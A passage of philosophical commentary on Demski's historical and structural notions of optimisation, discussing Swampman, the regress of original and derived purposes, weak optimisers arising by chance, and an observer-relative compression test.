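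For this to work, something has to make accuracy the criterion by which Swampman's brain selects beliefs, and there was no earlier process to do that. An evolutionary theorist can end the explanation with natural selection, since animals with better eyes leave more offspring without anybody setting that as a goal. Demski has to end his explanation with the brain, so he has to say from its present structure what it is selecting for. His historical sense therefore relies on the structural one for any optimiser that evolution didn't produce.

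Demski approaches the regress from the other direction. If every purpose comes from an earlier one, there must be a first, so philosophers distinguish *original* purposes from *derived* ones like a hammer's. He thinks the structural sense makes this distinction unimportant, because weak optimisers can arise by chance and select for stronger ones, so that purpose appears gradually. That answers the regress, but "weak optimiser" is then a description that some observer finds explanatory, and the gas and the stuck robot show how easily such descriptions can fit. John's compression test would exclude many of them, but its result would depend on the observer's background knowledge. Demski calls the discussion too loose for firm conclusions and expects there to be many more notions of optimisation than these two.
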